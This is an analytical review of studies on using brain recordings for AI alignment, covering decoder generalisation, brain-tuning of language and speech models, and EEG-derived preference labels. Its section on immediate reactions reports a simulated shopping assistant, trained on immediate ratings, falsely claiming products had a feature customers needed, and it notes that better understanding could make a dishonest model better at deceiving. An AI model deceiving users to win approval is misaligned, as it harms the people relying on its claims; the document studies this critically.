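In recent tests, decoders performed poorly on new people. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded fNIRS from 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a Flappy Bird game. The researchers used decoders to estimate from the recordings how well the robot or game character was performing. The table averages the F1 scores they report for six conditions. F1 falls when a decoder misses cases or raises false alarms.

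| Test data | Good or bad performance (chance 0.50) | Three levels of performance (chance 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| More data from the people in the training set | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A new person, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The researchers calibrated the decoder by training it further on about 20% of the new person's data. They describe the improvement for two levels as nearly 17%, but the averages in the table imply about 13%. Even the calibrated scores may be too high. The decoders used windows of five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data, and Santaniello and colleagues do not describe any step to keep neighbours on the same side of the split. The labels also describe what happened on the screen, which a computer could assess without a brain recording.

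EEG decoders have similar trouble with new people. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tests whether a decoder can tell which of five vowels a new listener heard, and finds limited evidence that it can. *NeuralBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for brain decoders, allows some tasks to include training data from the people being tested, because decoders often can't beat chance without it.

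Evidence on new sessions is harder to interpret. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compares testing decoders on a mixture of each person's data with testing them on a held-out session, run or block. Mixing raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. However, accuracy was only 25% to 33% in every comparison, so holding data out could not lower it much. More accurate decoders could lose more. Only one of the three datasets was tested with a whole session held out. Its accuracy was 26.0% mixed and 27.9% held out with one set of features, and 25.4% and 25.1% with the other.

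### Does calibration defeat the purpose?

For someone who can press a button, calibration requires the ratings that the decoder is supposed to replace. The text-only baseline should get the same ratings. Zhang and colleagues' recording sessions lasted about 90 minutes. If each decoded verdict saves one second over a button press, the user would need 5,400 verdicts to make up for a calibration session of that length, assuming the decoder is as accurate as the button. If the decoder doesn't transfer between sessions, the user would have to repeat some of the calibration each time.

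Calibration is less of a problem when developers record brain signals from a few raters to train a model for everyone, because only the raters need a calibrated decoder. The test on new people then applies to the model's outputs.

Calibration may be worthwhile for people who can't speak or press a button, because a personal decoder could give them a way to respond. A researcher could train the decoder without needing a response by asking the person to look for a particular fact or judge an answer by a particular standard, then using that assigned goal as the training label. But the researcher can't be sure the person followed the instruction, and the decoder would still have to work on goals the person chose.

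### Immediate reactions and considered intentions

People may like an answer when they read it and regret following it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RLHS*, using language models as both the shopping assistant and the customer. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a feature the customer needed; otherwise, its score was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored zero. As they trained an assistant on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the average purchase score fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the simulated customers saw the outcome before rating the assistant, both measures improved.

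Real users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, including those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where users' values or actions seemed to have been distorted, and those users often expressed regret.

A brain recording made during reading probably wouldn't solve this problem. A perfect satisfaction decoder would simply detect the customer's pleasure at the false claim. More generally, let S be the person's state of mind while reading and Z′ their considered view later. If the recording B carries information about Z′ only through S, then:

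$$I(Z'; B) \le I(Z'; S)$$

A recording can't contain more about a person's later view than their mind did at the time, so it can't reflect a flight that is cancelled afterwards or a fact the person has yet to discover.

B could still improve on an immediate rating if S includes doubts that the rating leaves out. Researchers could test this by collecting ratings before and after people act on an answer, then checking whether B helps predict which ratings will fall. The baseline should include the text, the first rating and the person's stated confidence.

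A recording might also track a goal someone keeps in mind while reading, such as finding a drug's side effects. The fMRI experiments that Wisniewski reviews decoded intentions while people held them in mind before acting. But a wish that someone isn't thinking about, such as spending less money, may leave little trace in the recording. Asking people to think through the consequences of an answer while wearing the headset might bring such wishes to mind. But they could then also give a more considered rating, and the recording would have to add information beyond that rating.

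## Whether a higher brain-predictivity score means better behaviour

Some researchers hope that brain data can improve alignment without decoding people's intentions. They reason that a model whose activations predict brain activity well probably represents language much as people do, and so will probably behave more as people intend. Merlin and Toneva mention the view that such models "may be safer and more trustworthy". Papers in this area call a high brain-predictivity score "brain alignment", which makes the inference sound true by definition. But the score describes a model's activations, not its outputs, so researchers have to show that a higher score leads to better-aligned behaviour.

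### Comparing models and changing one model

One kind of evidence comes from scoring many models and checking whether those with higher scores also behave better. But larger models trained on more text may do better on both. Suppose that, across a set of models, size correlates at 0.8 with both the brain-predictivity score and instruction-following, and that nothing else connects the score to instruction-following. The score and instruction-following will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but raising a model's score without making the model larger will not change how well it follows instructions.

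Even the link between the score and general ability is uncertain, since it did not hold up in Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis.

The other kind of evidence comes from raising or lowering a single model's score and measuring how its behaviour changes. This removes the problem of size, but researchers can't set the score directly. They change it through training, which may also affect the model's fluency and knowledge of grammar. They therefore need a comparison model that had the same training without the change in score, and they need to know what else changed.

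### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (ICLR 2026) ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well, then tested the models' linguistic competence.

The researchers used three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The brain data came from two public fMRI datasets. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, which gave 1,211 brain images per person. In the other, six people read 11 stories from a radio programme, *The Moth Radio Hour*, which gave 4,028 images per person.

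Each model had two tasks during fine-tuning. One was its usual task of predicting words in the text. For the other, the researchers attached a linear layer that learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's activations. Between this layer and the model they placed a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the training signal on its way back into the model. The linear layer therefore kept getting better at using whatever the activations contained about the brain, and the model kept changing to make that harder. The total loss was:

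$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$$

The first term is the ordinary word-prediction loss. The second is minus the average squared correlation between predicted and measured activity. Squaring makes sense because a strongly negative correlation would still mean that the activations carried information about the brain.

The comparison model, which Merlin and Toneva call "brain-preserving", had the same adversarial fine-tuning but with the fMRI images in a random order, so there was no match between text and brain activity for the training to remove. The researchers made several pairs of models for each participant, each time holding out a different part of the text. They kept a participant's models only if the misaligned ones had a significantly lower brain-predictivity score than the brain-preserving ones and did not differ significantly from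 them in word prediction. For BERT and the Harry Potter chapter, the models for six of the eight participants met both criteria.

The researchers then tested the models on Holmes, a collection of more than 200 datasets about language. For each dataset, a simple classifier uses a model's activations to answer a question about a text, such as whether the subject agrees with the verb, whether a noun refers to something alive, or whether the sentence contains a negation. The datasets cover syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse.

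The misaligned models did significantly worse than the brain-preserving ones when averaged over the three models and two sets of recordings. The middle column below gives the separate results. The last column compares the original models with "brain-tuned" versions, which Merlin and Toneva trained to predict brain activity better.

| Model and text | Misaligned compared with brain-preserving | Brain-tuned compared with the original |
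|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001), in all five areas | No significant gain in any area |
| BERT, radio stories | Worse (p < 0.01), in syntax and semantics | Better (p < 0.05), in syntax |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Worse, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | Significantly better only in discourse |
| GPT-2, radio stories | No consistent difference | Better (p < 0.001), in reasoning and discourse |
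| Llama, Harry Potter | Worse (p < 0.001), in syntax and semantics | Better (p < 0.001), in syntax and semantics |
| Llama, radio stories | Worse (p < 0.001), in syntax and morphology | Better (p < 0.01), in syntax |

The failure with GPT-2 on the radio stories slightly supports the researchers' account. Training significantly lowered BERT's brain-predictivity score for all six readers, but GPT-2's for only three. The effect on language tasks was also smaller for GPT-2.

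We can't easily tell how large the losses were, because Merlin and Toneva report win rates (how often one model significantly beat the other on a dataset) and don't give the losses in percentage points. To decide each win, they trained the classifier six times from different random starting points and compared the results with a t-test. If the six runs agree closely, a difference of half a percentage point can count as a win, just as a difference of 20 points does. The published results are therefore compatible with many small losses, although the title says that the models "lose their mind".

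### Whether the training also removed linguistic information

It almost certainly did. A language model's activations can predict only the part of a recording that depends on the text, labelled g(T) in the section on control signals. The brain responds to the length, frequency, grammatical role and meaning of words. A model can become worse at predicting that response only by discarding such features or making them harder to extract. Holmes tests for many of the same features, and its syntax tasks even include sentence length and readability.

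The brain-preserving model does not control for this. Shuffled images have no stable relation to the text, so the reversed training signal had no particular linguistic feature to remove. The two models had equal amounts of adversarial training but probably lost different amounts of linguistic information.

A better control would use the same gradient reversal against a target that involves no brain data, such as another language model's activations or a list of each word's length, frequency and part of speech. Researchers could adjust the training strength until each target was equally hard to predict. If the models then did equally badly on Holmes, the damage would come from losing information about text, whatever the target. If removing brain-predictive features did more damage, brain recordings would be a better guide than the other targets to which features matter.

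The match in word prediction does not settle the question either. Merlin and Toneva measured word prediction on held-out parts of the same chapter or stories, and a model might still predict those words well after losing distinctions that matter in other texts. A non-significant difference also does not prove equal performance, particularly in a small sample.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that some of the text features that predict brain activity are also needed for tests of grammar and meaning. Earlier work had found that sentence length and position account for much of the brain-predictivity score on some datasets, but the losses in semantics suggest that the score also reflects features useful for processing meaning.

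The experiment provides little evidence about behaviour, however, because the Holmes classifiers test a model's activations, not what it writes. Kwon found that a model often failed to act on an intention that a probe could detect in its activations. The brain-predictivity score and the Holmes results both depend on how easily a simple classifier or regression can extract information from activations, so it isn't surprising that they fall together.

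### Training models to predict the brain better

The brain-tuned models in the table test the opposite change. They beat their brain-preserving counterparts for all three models and both sets of recordings. However, they had correctly ordered fMRI images instead of shuffled ones, and they were also trained without the gradient reversal used on the brain-preserving models. Some of the difference could therefore come from damage done by the reversal.

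The comparison with the original models avoids that problem, and its results are mixed. Its weakness is that only the brain-tuned models were also trained to predict words from the stories. There is no comparison with a model tuned on the same text and shuffled images without gradient reversal.

Most other work on brain-tuning uses speech models, which take in sound instead of text. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of WavLM on fMRI from each of three people, who had each listened to between 17.8 and 19.7 hours of stories. To measure the effect, they discarded the layer that had learned to predict brain activity, fitted a new regression from the model's activations, and tested it on a story kept out of training. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 12.5% higher than with the original WavLM.

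The researchers also tuned WavLM to predict the activations of LLaMA 33B, a text model, as it processed transcripts of the stories. This tuning used no brain data, but it raised the brain-predictivity score by 11.1%, about 89% of the improvement from fMRI tuning. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the fMRI may contain more relevant semantic content than LLaMA's activations. That is possible, but the fMRI-tuned model also had the advantage of training on the kind of data used in the test. With only three participants, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is weak evidence that the recordings contain more semantic content.

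Tuning improved predictions by about 4% across auditory cortex as a whole but made them worse in early auditory cortex, which processes basic features of sound. The researchers also fitted regressions to predict features of sound and word meaning from the model's activations, and the results suggested that the model had gained information about meaning and lost some about sound. When they tuned only on auditory cortex, the improvement there rose to 5.5%, while the improvement elsewhere fell from 13% to 11%. The average score can therefore rise even when predictions get worse in some part of the brain, so anyone who wants to infer good behaviour from the score has to say which regions should count. Scores in regions that respond to the sound of speech seem unlikely to indicate whether a model is honest.

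A model tuned on one person's recordings also predicted the other two people's brain activity better, by at least 7%. This is useful if developers want to record a few volunteers and improve a model for everybody. It also suggests that the models mainly learned people's shared responses to speech.

Moussa and Toneva (October 2025) extended this work in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They tuned two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, jointly on fMRI data from three people, then tested them on people whose data they had not used for tuning. With about a fifth of the usual fMRI data from a new person, the tuned models predicted that person's brain activity as well as the original models did with all of it. With all the data, the tuned models scored up to 50% higher than the originals. They also scored higher on a separate dataset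 in which 16 people listened to a 56-minute story.

Moussa and Toneva also measured performance on two language tasks, identifying speech sounds and predicting a sentence's phonetic type. Brain-tuning improved both, and more recordings gave larger gains. But the brain-tuned models only matched models tuned on the activations of Llama 2, a text model.

However, tuning on Llama 2 activations did not produce the same steady rise in brain-predictivity scores as tuning on growing amounts of brain data. The brain-tuned models therefore seem to have gained an advantage in predicting brain activity but not on the tasks. Two phonetic tasks are a narrow test, and brain data might do better on others. Still, this comparison matters most to a developer, because Llama 2 activations are far easier to collect than fMRI data, which require hours in a scanner.

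Any model tuned on fMRI could be learning quirks of the scanner or of the blood response. *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) tested the fMRI-tuned models on data from a different instrument, electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes implanted on the surface of the brain. The data came from nine patients, with 1,268 electrodes between them, who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. The tuned models predicted the patients' brain activity better than the original WavLM did in all three regions tested.

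The improvement extended to changes in brain activity too fast for fMRI to record. Vaidya and colleagues' fMRI data had one image every two seconds, so it could not capture fluctuations faster than 0.25 cycles per second. Tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16% below that frequency and by 0.602% above it. These reductions are small, but a scanner artefact could not easily produce them in different people who heard a different recording. This is good evidence that the models learned something real about how brains respond to speech. However, the experiment again measured prediction of brain activity, so it does not show whether the models became better at anything else.

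### When the score and the behaviour separate

Training on brain data can improve a language model's behaviour without consistently raising its brain-predictivity score. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on fMRI data from people solving logic problems, and the models became more accurate on new problems. The similarity measure that the researchers had designed for the training rose substantially, but the standard brain-predictivity score did not consistently rise or fall.

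The training measure compares the model's predicted pattern across voxels with the pattern in the person's brain, one problem at a time. For each voxel, the standard score measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the recording from problem to problem. Suppose a voxel's responses to three problems are 10, 11 and 12, and a model predicts 0, 1 and 2. The correlation is already perfect, so adding 10 to every prediction would make each one exactly right without changing the correlation.

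Xiao and colleagues' method deliberately includes a change of this kind. If W holds the regression weights that convert activations x into predicted brain activity and b is the regression's intercept, the usual prediction is Wx + b. The researchers left out b when they calculated how to change the activations. When similarity is measured by squared error, this adds a term to the change:

$$\Delta = W^{\top} b$$

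The average brain response is the same for every problem. If it shifts a layer's activations by the same amount each time, the layer's standard brain-predictivity score doesn't change, even if the shift affects the model's answers. Including the average response made the intervention work better, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it had a negligible effect when the researchers combined it with random signals in place of the rest of the fMRI data.

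Xiao and colleagues offer two other reasons. People averaged 86.4% accuracy on this dataset, so a model that resembled them more closely would not always be more accurate. The training also used brain data mainly to correct a model's wrong answers, while the standard score covers all the problems.

The researchers also took problems that a model had already solved and pushed its activations towards people's brain activity. The share of answers that became wrong ranged from 1.6% with the smallest push to 37.6% with the largest. Greater similarity to the brain therefore did not guarantee a better answer. This does not prove that the human activity itself was misleading, because large pushes in any direction can disrupt a model.

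In the same study, Xiao and colleagues ran a small test that bears more directly on alignment. They compared Qwen2-7B and Llama2-7B with their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to do what users ask. Instruction tuning changes behaviour a great deal, so if following people's wishes went with a higher brain-predictivity score, the tuned versions should score higher. The scores were similar in each pair. However, the test covered only two pairs of models and used brain activity recorded during logic problems. Recordings of people judging whether an answer was helpful might give a different result.

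Researchers could respond by training a model to maximise the score directly. However, Xiao and colleagues cite work by Cloos and colleagues showing that a higher similarity score does not guarantee that a model encodes the information a task needs. Suppose a person's intention accounts for 1% of the reproducible variance in a recording. If a model captured the other 99% perfectly and nothing about the intention, its correlation with the recording would be √0.99, or 99.5%, of the noise ceiling. Further training on the same score would do little to make the model learn the intention, which is the part that matters for alignment.

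### Honesty, harm and intent

No published study appears to have tested whether a model with a higher brain-predictivity score is more honest, avoids harm more reliably or follows people's intentions more closely. The studies above measured knowledge of grammar and meaning, recognition of speech sounds, logical accuracy, or the prediction of more brain activity.

The closest study to a test of this question is an attempt to improve models' moral judgement, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* mentions. A small team used fMRI data from an earlier experiment in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated them on a four-point scale. The team fine-tuned four BERT-like models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of each scenario. They also trained the models on the part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral questions, that covers everyday right and wrong. They then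 compared these models with others trained on ETHICS alone.

Adding the fMRI data did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS. One model, BERT-large, did 2.5% better on the ordinary test questions and 1% better on a harder set, but both differences were within the range of error. The team made about 450 training runs, so chance would produce an occasional small gain.

This result is weak evidence against the inference because the training did not raise the models' brain-predictivity scores either, so the experiment did not test the effect of a higher score. The models may have had little chance to learn from the brain data, because the team had to summarise each scenario's brain activity in a few time points at most, and the models had to predict it from the activations for a single token. Even a successful result would have shown only that the models classified moral questions more accurately,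 and a model that labels lying as wrong can still lie.

There is a reasonable indirect argument that a higher brain-predictivity score means better behaviour. A model has to understand a request to do what the person wants, so if brain-tuning improves its grasp of meaning, it may reduce mistakes caused by misunderstanding. The results on semantics and syntax give this argument some support, although text-based training might produce the same improvement more cheaply.

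The argument does not extend to a model that understands the request but does something else. Deceiving people also requires knowing how they will interpret words, so the same improvement could make a dishonest model better at deceiving them. Most brain-tuning data come from people listening to stories, and a liar and an honest person may follow a story similarly. To test whether brain data can make a model more honest, researchers would have to tune it on recordings in which honesty affects brain activity, raise its score on new recordings of that kind, and then check what it tells people when it has a reason to mislead them.

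## EEG as a source of preference labels

One approach to alignment is to decode a person's verdict on a text or an image from EEG and use it in place of a rating. This is more direct than brain-tuning, which changes a model without finding out what anyone wants. Two studies have gone from EEG recordings to changed outputs this way. Harada and Oseki used decoded labels to fine-tune a language model, and Zhang and colleagues used decoded verdicts to decide when to revise an image.

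### From film reviews to labels

Harada and Oseki used ZuCo, a public dataset of EEG and eye movements from 12 people who read about 400 sentences from film reviews. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and were already labeled, 140 as positive, 137 as neutral and 123 as negative. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones, and treated the positive sentence in every pair as the preferred one.

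For each word, they took 840 numbers from the EEG recorded while the reader's eyes rested on it. A small network converted these numbers into the format in which Llama-3-8B represents words, and the model received both the text and the EEG. The researchers replaced its output layer so that it gave each sentence a single score, and trained it to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}\right)$$

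Here s₊ is the score of the preferred sentence in a pair and s₋ is the score of the other. The loss shrinks as s₊ rises above s₋. For testing, Harada and Oseki split the sentences into ten groups and kept each group out of training in turn, so the decoder could not have memorized the test sentences. The table shows how often the decoder picked the more positive sentence.

| Decoder's input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
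|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG improved on text alone by 3.6 percentage points with one model and 2.5 with the other. With the first model, EEG outperformed noise by 7.5 points, but more than half of that gap exists because the decoder did worse with noise than with text alone.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) shows that EEG can beat noise without improving a reward model. In the study, 21 people compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text, which is much closer to ordinary preference labelling than reading film reviews. Real EEG consistently beat noise there too, but adding it to existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone.

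The gain for Llama-3-8B also depends on few sentences. Harada and Oseki tested 3,640 pairs, so the 3.6-point gain amounts to about 131 pairs. Each positive sentence appeared in about 26 pairs, so the whole gain could come from five positive sentences moving from the bottom of their test groups to the top. More sentences probably moved by smaller amounts, but any significance test should still treat the sentences, not the pairs, as the independent observations. Harada and Oseki mark the gains as significant without naming the test.

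Ten groups, each with about 14 positive sentences and 26 others, give 3,640 pairs. That is one verdict per pair of sentences, although 12 people took part, and Harada and Oseki do not explain how they combined the readers' recordings. If they averaged them, they removed most of what was particular to any one reader.

### Whose opinion did the decoder learn?

The decoder's target was the dataset's label, but the readers did not always agree with that label. An early report on the project, Harada and Oseki's *認知フィードバック* ("Cognitive Feedback", 2024), compared the labels with readers' ratings of a small sample of the sentences. The ratings matched the labels 79.5% of the time on average, ranging from 54% for one reader to 91% for two others. A decoder that captured a reader's opinion perfectly would be marked wrong whenever that reader disagreed with the dataset.

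Researchers could use these disagreements to test, without new recordings, whether the EEG matches the reader's rating or the dataset's label. The published percentages imply that each reader rated about 46 sentences, which gives roughly 110 disagreements across the 12 readers. If the EEG matches the reader's rating, it contains something personal that the text does not reveal, but if it matches the dataset's label, it is probably reflecting the words.

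The EEG features may also contain information about eye movements, because they cover only the time that a reader's eyes rested on each word. Skipped words have no such period, and people tend to skip short, predictable words. In the 2024 version, a small decoder was right 70.4% of the time with EEG alone, 54.5% with gaze alone, and 62.8% with both. The higher score with EEG alone than with gaze alone is some evidence that the EEG is more than a record of where people looked. However, adding gaze to EEG should not have lowered accuracy much even if gaze were useless, so the decoder was probably overfitting. Its poor score with gaze alone is therefore weak evidence that gaze contains little information about sentiment.

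Harada and Oseki's experiment doesn't yet show that decoding saves annotators any work. To label the 40 or so sentences in each test group, the decoder needed existing labels for the other 360, and over the ten rounds it used every label in the dataset. Participants also had to work out the sentiment of each sentence, so they did the mental work of labelling without most of the button presses. Someone reading for pleasure might produce a weaker signal.

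A fair test of whether EEG saves labelling effort would be to train an EEG decoder on a small set of labelled sentences, use it to label a much larger set, and compare the result with that of a text-only decoder trained on the same small set. The text-only decoder could label new sentences without another recording.

### What the labels did to the language model

Harada and Oseki then used the decoded labels to train GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, to write more positive film reviews. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. It minimises:

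$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

Here y₊ is the preferred text and y₋ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives a text the probability π, and the starting model gives it π_ref. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model, and N is the number of pairs. Training makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one.

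The EEG affects this formula only by deciding which text in a pair is y₊. If the text-only decoder and the EEG decoder choose the same text, that pair trains the language model in the same way. EEG can therefore change the model only through the pairs on which the two decoders disagree.

There were probably few such pairs in the main comparison. Human ratings existed for only 47 sentences, from which Harada and Oseki made 506 pairs. They trained three models on these pairs, one with labels from the human ratings, one with labels from the text-only decoder and one with labels from the EEG decoder. If EEG improved accuracy by 3.6 points on these pairs, as it did overall, it corrected about 18 more labels than it made wrong.

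Harada and Oseki had each trained model continue either the phrase "movie review:", which they had also used in training, or the first ten words of a neutral or negative review that was not in ZuCo. GPT-4o then judged which model's text was more positive, with ties allowed. They present the win rates in a chart and say the EEG-trained model is "comparable to, or slightly surpasses" the models trained on other feedback. All three label sources, including the one that required no people, therefore worked about equally well.

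A tie with human ratings does not show that EEG labels are as good as human labels, because the experiment may have been too insensitive to separate good labels from mediocre ones. Training on the dataset's own labels, and on labels with a known share of deliberate errors, would have shown how much label quality mattered. Harada and Oseki also found that the model's output became more positive as they added EEG-labelled pairs, up to the full 3,640. Adding text-labelled pairs would probably have had a similar effect.

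A version from March 2025, *Cognitive Preference Optimization* (Harada and Oseki, 2025), is cleaner in one respect because its decoder labeled the same 506 pairs from EEG alone, without any text. The paper then used those labels to train the smaller GPT-2-medium. GPT-4o rated the resulting model no better or worse than one trained on human ratings when it compared the two directly. The EEG-trained model had a slight advantage when GPT-4o compared each of them with the starting model, but such a small difference, seen in only one of the two comparisons, could easily be chance. This version still provides modest evidence that a language model can learn a simple preference from labels that come only from EEG, although the decoder must first be trained on labels that someone has supplied.

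All these experiments measured how positive the text sounded, not behavioural alignment. In one of Harada and Oseki's examples, the prompt was the start of a negative review that questions whether "we really need a 77-minute film". The trained model answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the players of a game. A sentiment classifier counted this as a success, but someone who had begun that review would have wanted a different continuation.

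### A cheaper source of implicit feedback

If the aim is to learn what people prefer without asking them, EEG should be compared with mouse tracking and webcam eye tracking. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 multi-turn questions that 59 online workers asked language models. They also recorded the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where the workers looked.

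A reward model that used only the answer text predicted the workers' preferences 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. When the researchers trained eight language models on the feedback with DPO, the relative improvement in response quality nearly tripled.

The nine-point gain isn't directly comparable with the 3.6 points from EEG, because the tasks differ and Chang and colleagues' text baseline left more room for improvement. But it shows that behaviour recorded with equipment most people already own can reveal a good deal about private preferences. Neither of the two main EEG studies tested whether brain signals would add anything to such behavioural data.

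### An EEG signal that decides when to revise

Zhang and colleagues asked people for their own verdicts on images, so their labels are closer to preferences than sentiment labels are. GPT-4o wrote 450 image prompts, and the researchers chose 130 of them to cover 14 kinds of difficulty, such as showing the right number of objects. Each of the ten participants read a prompt for five seconds, saw it beside an image for three seconds, and then pressed a button to say whether the image was satisfactory. After dropping trials in which a person's two verdicts differed, the researchers randomly selected at most 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials from each person. The decoder's accuracy therefore comes from no more than 1,000 of the 1,300 trials, with equal numbers of each verdict, so guessing would score 50%.

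The best decoder, LaBraM, was right 80.68% of the time. Other researchers had pretrained this network on a large collection of EEG recordings. A support vector machine with hand-designed features, a much simpler method, reached 77.85%. Accuracy was above chance for all ten participants. This is good evidence that the recordings contained something related to the verdicts, and that the result did not depend on one elaborate network.

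It is harder to say what the decoders picked up, partly because Zhang and colleagues do not state how they split the trials into training and test sets. They mention folds when describing one decoder, but not whether each fold held out trials, blocks, images or people. The random order of the trials gives some protection against slow drift. But all the participants seem to have judged the same 130 images. If the training data included other people's EEG responses to a test image, a decoder could learn the typical response to that image and the verdict most people gave it.

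Zhang and colleagues argue that the decoder detects evaluation rather than preparation for the button press. Accuracy peaked at least a second before the press, and electrodes over the brain's motor areas contributed little. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy the most, to 75.88%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the frontal cortex's role in judgement.

The argument about movement is reasonable, but the frontal electrodes are also the closest to the eyes, and people may look at a flawed image differently, such as by going back to count the objects. The researchers recorded four eye channels but discarded them before training, and they describe no step for removing eye signals from the other channels. Training a decoder on those four channels alone would be a simple way to test whether eye movements predict the labels. Accuracy remained well above chance without the frontal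 electrodes, so eye signals picked up there are unlikely to explain the whole result, but eye signals also spread across the scalp.

Alternatively, the EEG may reflect visible features of the image. The prompts often had requirements that anyone could check, so a model that saw only the prompt and the image could have predicted many of the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues already used such a model in their evaluation to compute a "VQA score", the probability the model gives that an image matches its prompt, but they did not test how well the score predicted satisfaction or whether EEG improved on it.

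### What the live loop did and did not test

In the second experiment, the decoder controlled whether a system revised its images. Zhang and colleagues tried this with seven image generators, and five people rated the results. The table gives the share of images that people found satisfactory and the average rating out of five. The percentages are all multiples of 1/210, so each probably comes from 210 judgements.

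| Image generator | Satisfactory, first image | Satisfactory, after the loop | Average rating, first image | Average rating, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56 | 3.08 |
| Wanx-v1 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 2.62 | 2.91 |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33.3% | 65.2% | 3.34 | 3.81 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 3.31 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67 | 4.16 |
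| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55.2% | 92.4% | 3.64 | 4.06 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13 | 4.23 |

The improvements are large and appear with every generator, but the two measures don't always agree. With Doubao-seedream-4-0, the satisfactory share rose by 37 percentage points while the average rating rose by only 0.1 points. An appendix gives the success rate of the strongest commercial generators on the difficult prompts as about 70–75%, which matches neither of the first two columns. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the five raters knew which images were first attempts, or whether they were among the ten people who had supplied the training data.

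The experiment had no condition in which the system always revised the image, revised it at random, or decided whether to revise it from the prompt and image alone. In many similar systems, a model checks each draft and decides whether to revise it. Zhang and colleagues replaced that check with EEG but did not compare the two.

One paper argues that quality rose steadily over five rounds, so the EEG must provide "a consistent optimization gradient" rather than a random restart. But the EEG is used only to decide whether to revise, so a competent rewriting model could produce the same steady rise without any brain signal.

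A calculation shows why the missing conditions matter. Suppose 65% of first images are satisfactory, as with GPT-4o Image, and the decoder is right 81% of the time for good and bad images alike, with independent errors. The system can make up to five revisions. In the middle column below, rewriting the prompt is no better than generating another image at random, so every image has a 65% chance of being satisfactory. In the last column, rewriting raises that chance to 92% for every revised image.

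| Rule | Rewriting doesn't help | Rewriting helps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first image | 65% | 65% |
| Always revise once | 65% | 92% |
| Toss a coin after each image | 65% | 78.5% |
| Revise when the EEG decoder detects dissatisfaction | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The reported figure of 92.4% is fairly close to both results for the EEG rule. If rewriting doesn't help, the entire improvement comes from the EEG. If it does, the EEG adds half a percentage point over a rule that needs no recording, though it also avoids some unnecessary revisions.

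The rewriting must have improved the images from Stable Diffusion XL. Only 3.3% of its first images were satisfactory. At that rate, six independent attempts would include a satisfactory image only about 18% of the time, so even a perfect decoder could not have reached the reported 27.6% by choosing among redrawn images. The rewriting may have helped less with other generators. For Wanx-v1, the reported figure is about what redrawing with an 81% accurate decoder would give.

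Even in the middle column, the verdict could come from a source other than the brain. A model that judged the prompt and image with 81% accuracy would reach the same 88.5%, and having people give their verdict by pressing a button would work better than either the model or EEG.

### The case for users who cannot type

Zhang and colleagues intend the system mainly for people with ALS and similar conditions. They chose a yes-or-no signal because decoding free-form thoughts from EEG is not yet reliable enough for practical use. They suggest that later versions could also detect confidence, mental effort or emotion.

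That is a sensible choice given how noisy EEG is. But the loop starts from a written prompt, and GPT-4o wrote all the prompts in the experiment. A person who can't type would still need another way to say what the image should show. If they used an eye tracker or a helper to write the prompt, they could probably give their verdict on the image the same way.

Timing is a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues used the button press to choose which part of the recording to decode, and a person who can't press a button can't provide that marker. The researchers could instead measure from when the image appears, but people take different amounts of time to decide, so accuracy might fall. They would have to retrain and retest the decoder with that timing, preferably with the people it is meant to help.

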